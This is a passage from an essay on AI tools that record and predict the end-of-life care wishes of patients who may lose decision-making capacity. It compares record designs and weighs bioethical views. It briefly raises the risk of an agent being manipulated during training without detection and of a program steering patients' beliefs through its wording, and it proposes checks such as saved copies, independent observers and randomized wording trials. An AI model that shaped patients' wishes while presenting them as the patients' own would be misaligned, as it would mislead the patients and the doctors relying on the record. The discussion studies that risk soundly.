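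Some wishes may also need checking more often than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them to rate six priorities. The importance of extending life stayed stable for only 61% of them, compared with at least 80% for each of the other priorities, such as comfort and independence. An AI could reasonably ask Ruth every year about living longer, and less often about comfort. The evidence for this is thin, though, because Murali and colleagues found broad goals no more stable than preferences about particular treatments.

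Changes within a single conversation are even harder to interpret. Nine of the 15 Singapore participants revised at least one preference setting during their session. Their favourite activities hardly changed, but their goals of care and their tolerance for pain and cost did. After reading about a long decline that ended in a nursing home, participant 4 cut both of her tolerance ratings from 5 to 1. Sim and colleagues point out that some participants changed settings deliberately to steer the agent, so a program that treated every edit as a change of mind would sometimes mistake a correction for a new wish.

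### Imagining disability and living with it

Healthy people often refuse treatment because they expect disability to be unbearable. *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% of 5,373 older Americans would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. If people adapt to disability better than they expect, many of these refusals are based on a mistake. Psychologists use the term projection bias for the tendency to assume that present preferences will stay the same after a change in health or mood.

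Patients seem more willing to accept treatment in their current condition than in one they imagine. According to *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as CPR or a ventilator in their current health, but fewer would accept them if they were dependent or terminally ill.

That gap is weak evidence of adaptation, because the imagined states were also worse than the patients' own. Patients who found illness unbearable may have refused treatment and died before anyone could interview them. A better test would ask the same people before and after they became disabled. The nearest evidence in Auriemma's review comes from nine studies, which showed no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preferences. People may also adapt to a disability without changing their treatment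 wishes. For example, a woman can enjoy her days in a nursing home and still not want a ventilator.

Adaptation weakens some defences of directives more than others. Dworkin concedes that the case for following an old directive is very weak on the evidentiary view, because people are poor judges of what will be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced. On the integrity view, a directive can still hold if the patient turns out to be happy, because when she wrote it she may have been deciding what kind of life she wanted to have led.

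Ruth's remark about the nursing home could have been a prediction that she would be miserable there or a refusal to end her life that way even if she was happy. When she was 66, an AI could have asked her, "If you turned out to be content there, would you still want doctors to withhold antibiotics?" Few forms include a question like that. If Ruth had said yes, Dresser would still object, because the contented patient could lose a life she enjoys. But the answer would show whether Ruth had considered the possibility, and if she had said "no, treat me", Dworkin and Dresser would agree that doctors should treat her.

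### Three ways to keep a record

Designers could freeze the AI's record when Ruth first completes it, let her update it while she has capacity, or let the AI keep learning about her after she loses capacity.

| Design | What it gets wrong | Who could manipulate it | How people could detect drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen record | Misses every later change of mind | Anyone who influenced her when she made it | Ask her the same questions again while she has capacity |
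| Updated only while she has capacity | May save a passing mood, or an answer she gave as her capacity was failing | A relative who helps her with updates | Keep every version, and ask her to explain large changes |
| Keeps learning after capacity is lost | May present her reactions, or other people's reports of them, as her decisions | Anyone who cares for her or supplies information | Compare its answers with a saved copy from before she lost capacity |

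A frozen record is the easiest to audit, but the software that interprets it must also stay the same. If a company replaces the language model, the new one may interpret Ruth's word "prolonged" differently. New treatments can also make a "terminal" prognosis out of date within months or years, as participants 3 and 5 in Singapore pointed out, so a refusal based on an old prognosis may no longer express what the person cared about.

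Updating her wishes while she has capacity solves much of this, if Ruth does it. The greatest danger comes in the months when her capacity is fading. Her son might sit beside her, read out the questions and tap the answers he thinks she means. The record would then show a recent and detailed change, which a doctor would probably trust more than the old form. A change at that stage should require a conversation with someone independent, who sees her alone and checks that she understands the decision.

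A model that keeps learning after Ruth loses capacity would have the information that Dresser and Jaworska think matters. It could record that she smiles at her grandchildren, refuses food from one carer or cries when staff move her. But this new information could also outweigh her earlier wishes. Suppose the model starts with 30 answers she gave while competent and then receives one note a day from nursing staff. After a year, the notes would make up 92% of its entries. If it gave every entry equal weight, its account of what Ruth wants would come mostly from her carers. A care home that earned money from her stay could record every good day and leave out the bad ones, and she couldn't correct the notes.

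Sim and colleagues want safeguards against uncontrolled drift and warn that someone could manipulate an agent during training without anyone knowing the source of the manipulation. Comparing the agent with a saved copy would show that it had changed, but not whether Ruth had changed too. To assess whether she had, an outside observer who hadn't read the staff's notes could spend time with her and write a separate account.

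The best design would probably keep two records and never merge them. One would contain the decisions Ruth made while she had capacity, with nothing added after she lost it. The other would describe her present life and name whoever made each observation. Her family and doctors could then see any conflict between the records and argue about it, as Dworkin and Dresser do. If a model merged the records, the weights its developers chose would determine the result, which might appear as a single percentage.

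Earp and colleagues allow something similar. Their P4 is designed to predict the wishes a patient held when last autonomous, but they think people should also ask about her current attitudes, both as clues to those wishes and because the current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right.

### When to ask again and when to stop

Each answer should show the date Ruth last confirmed it, because one recent edit can make a whole record look current. If she changed her view on feeding tubes at 73 but last considered ventilators at 66, her doctors need both dates.

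Some events should prompt the AI to ask people about their wishes again. In Granada, illness and the death of a relative both affected people's preferences. Participant 2 in Singapore thought priorities change with life stage. In her view, a parent of young children clings to things that she, with grown-up children, could let go.

But an event should not change the record by itself. Ruth might want less treatment after losing her husband because she has seen what a ventilator involves, or because she is grieving and can't imagine enjoying anything again. The AI could save her new answer immediately, mark it as provisional and ask again a few weeks later. If she lost capacity in between, her family would see both answers and the reason for the delay. The delay should apply only to plans for future care. If Ruth has capacity and refuses a treatment doctors are offering her now, her refusal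 takes effect immediately.

Putting an expiry date on records could erase a patient's wishes when she most needs them. If records lapsed after five years, a woman who developed dementia at 70 would lose her record by 75, with no way to renew it. Time should count toward the expiry date only while she is able to confirm her answers. If she ignores repeated requests to confirm them while she has capacity, the AI should report that too, since her silence could mean that nothing has changed or that she has lost interest in the program.

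The AI should stop speaking for Ruth as soon as she regains capacity, even if her new decision contradicts everything in the record. It should also stop when a question goes beyond what she considered, unless she allowed it to make inferences.

The hardest case is a patient who can no longer make her own decisions but seems to want the opposite of what she recorded. An AI that kept arguing for Margo's directive while she reached for her paints would be taking Dworkin's side in an unresolved dispute. It could instead state her earlier wish once, with its date and her reasons, and leave the argument to people who can see her. Someone who agrees with Dworkin could object that this abandons Margo when she most needs an advocate. A patient could guard against that by saying in advance that she wants the AI to persist, but her family and doctors should still make the decision.

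### Whether training forms the wishes it records

The AI may help to create Ruth's wishes, though all three designs assume that it records wishes she already has. This may have happened in Singapore, when participants accepted recommendations that contradicted their own choices. Participants made each choice before seeing the recommendation for it, but by the second scenario they had read a page of the agent's reasoning about them. Only the first of each person's five choices, 15 of the 75 in total, came before any exposure to the agent's recommendations.

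On many medical questions, people may have no existing opinion to reveal. Ruth had probably never thought about an opening in her windpipe, so any conversation about it, including one with a doctor or her daughter, would help to form her opinion. That isn't a fault on the integrity view, which values people's capacity to shape their own lives. The worry is that her opinion might reflect the program's wording more than anything she cares about, much as a planning tool can steer people without recommending anything.

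Growing agreement between Ruth and the AI can't show whether the AI is learning her values or she is adopting its values, because either would produce more agreement.

Researchers could begin by asking people to make their choices again a few weeks later without the AI, in their own words and with some new scenarios. If someone returns to the answer she gave before using the AI, she may only have been going along with it. But a lasting change doesn't prove that the AI revealed a wish she already had, because a planted belief can also last for years. People also change some answers without AI, so the study needs a comparison group that works through the same scenarios alone.

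A stronger test would randomly assign people to versions of the AI that give the same medical facts but describe each decision differently. One might describe it mainly in terms of independence and another in terms of time with family. Suppose that a month later, away from the program, 40% of people who used the independence version refuse a feeding tube, compared with 25% of those who used the family version. Because assignment was random, the wording probably caused most of the 15-point gap. Researchers would need about 150 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. If the two groups gave similar answers, the program would probably be drawing out people's values more than supplying them, at least for that difference in wording.

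No experiment can show which of Ruth's answers the program shaped. But she could read her record a month later, learn how another version would have worded the question, and explain her choice to her daughter without the program's help. If she still stood by the answer, it would be reasonable to treat it as hers, even if she first put it into words while talking with the program.
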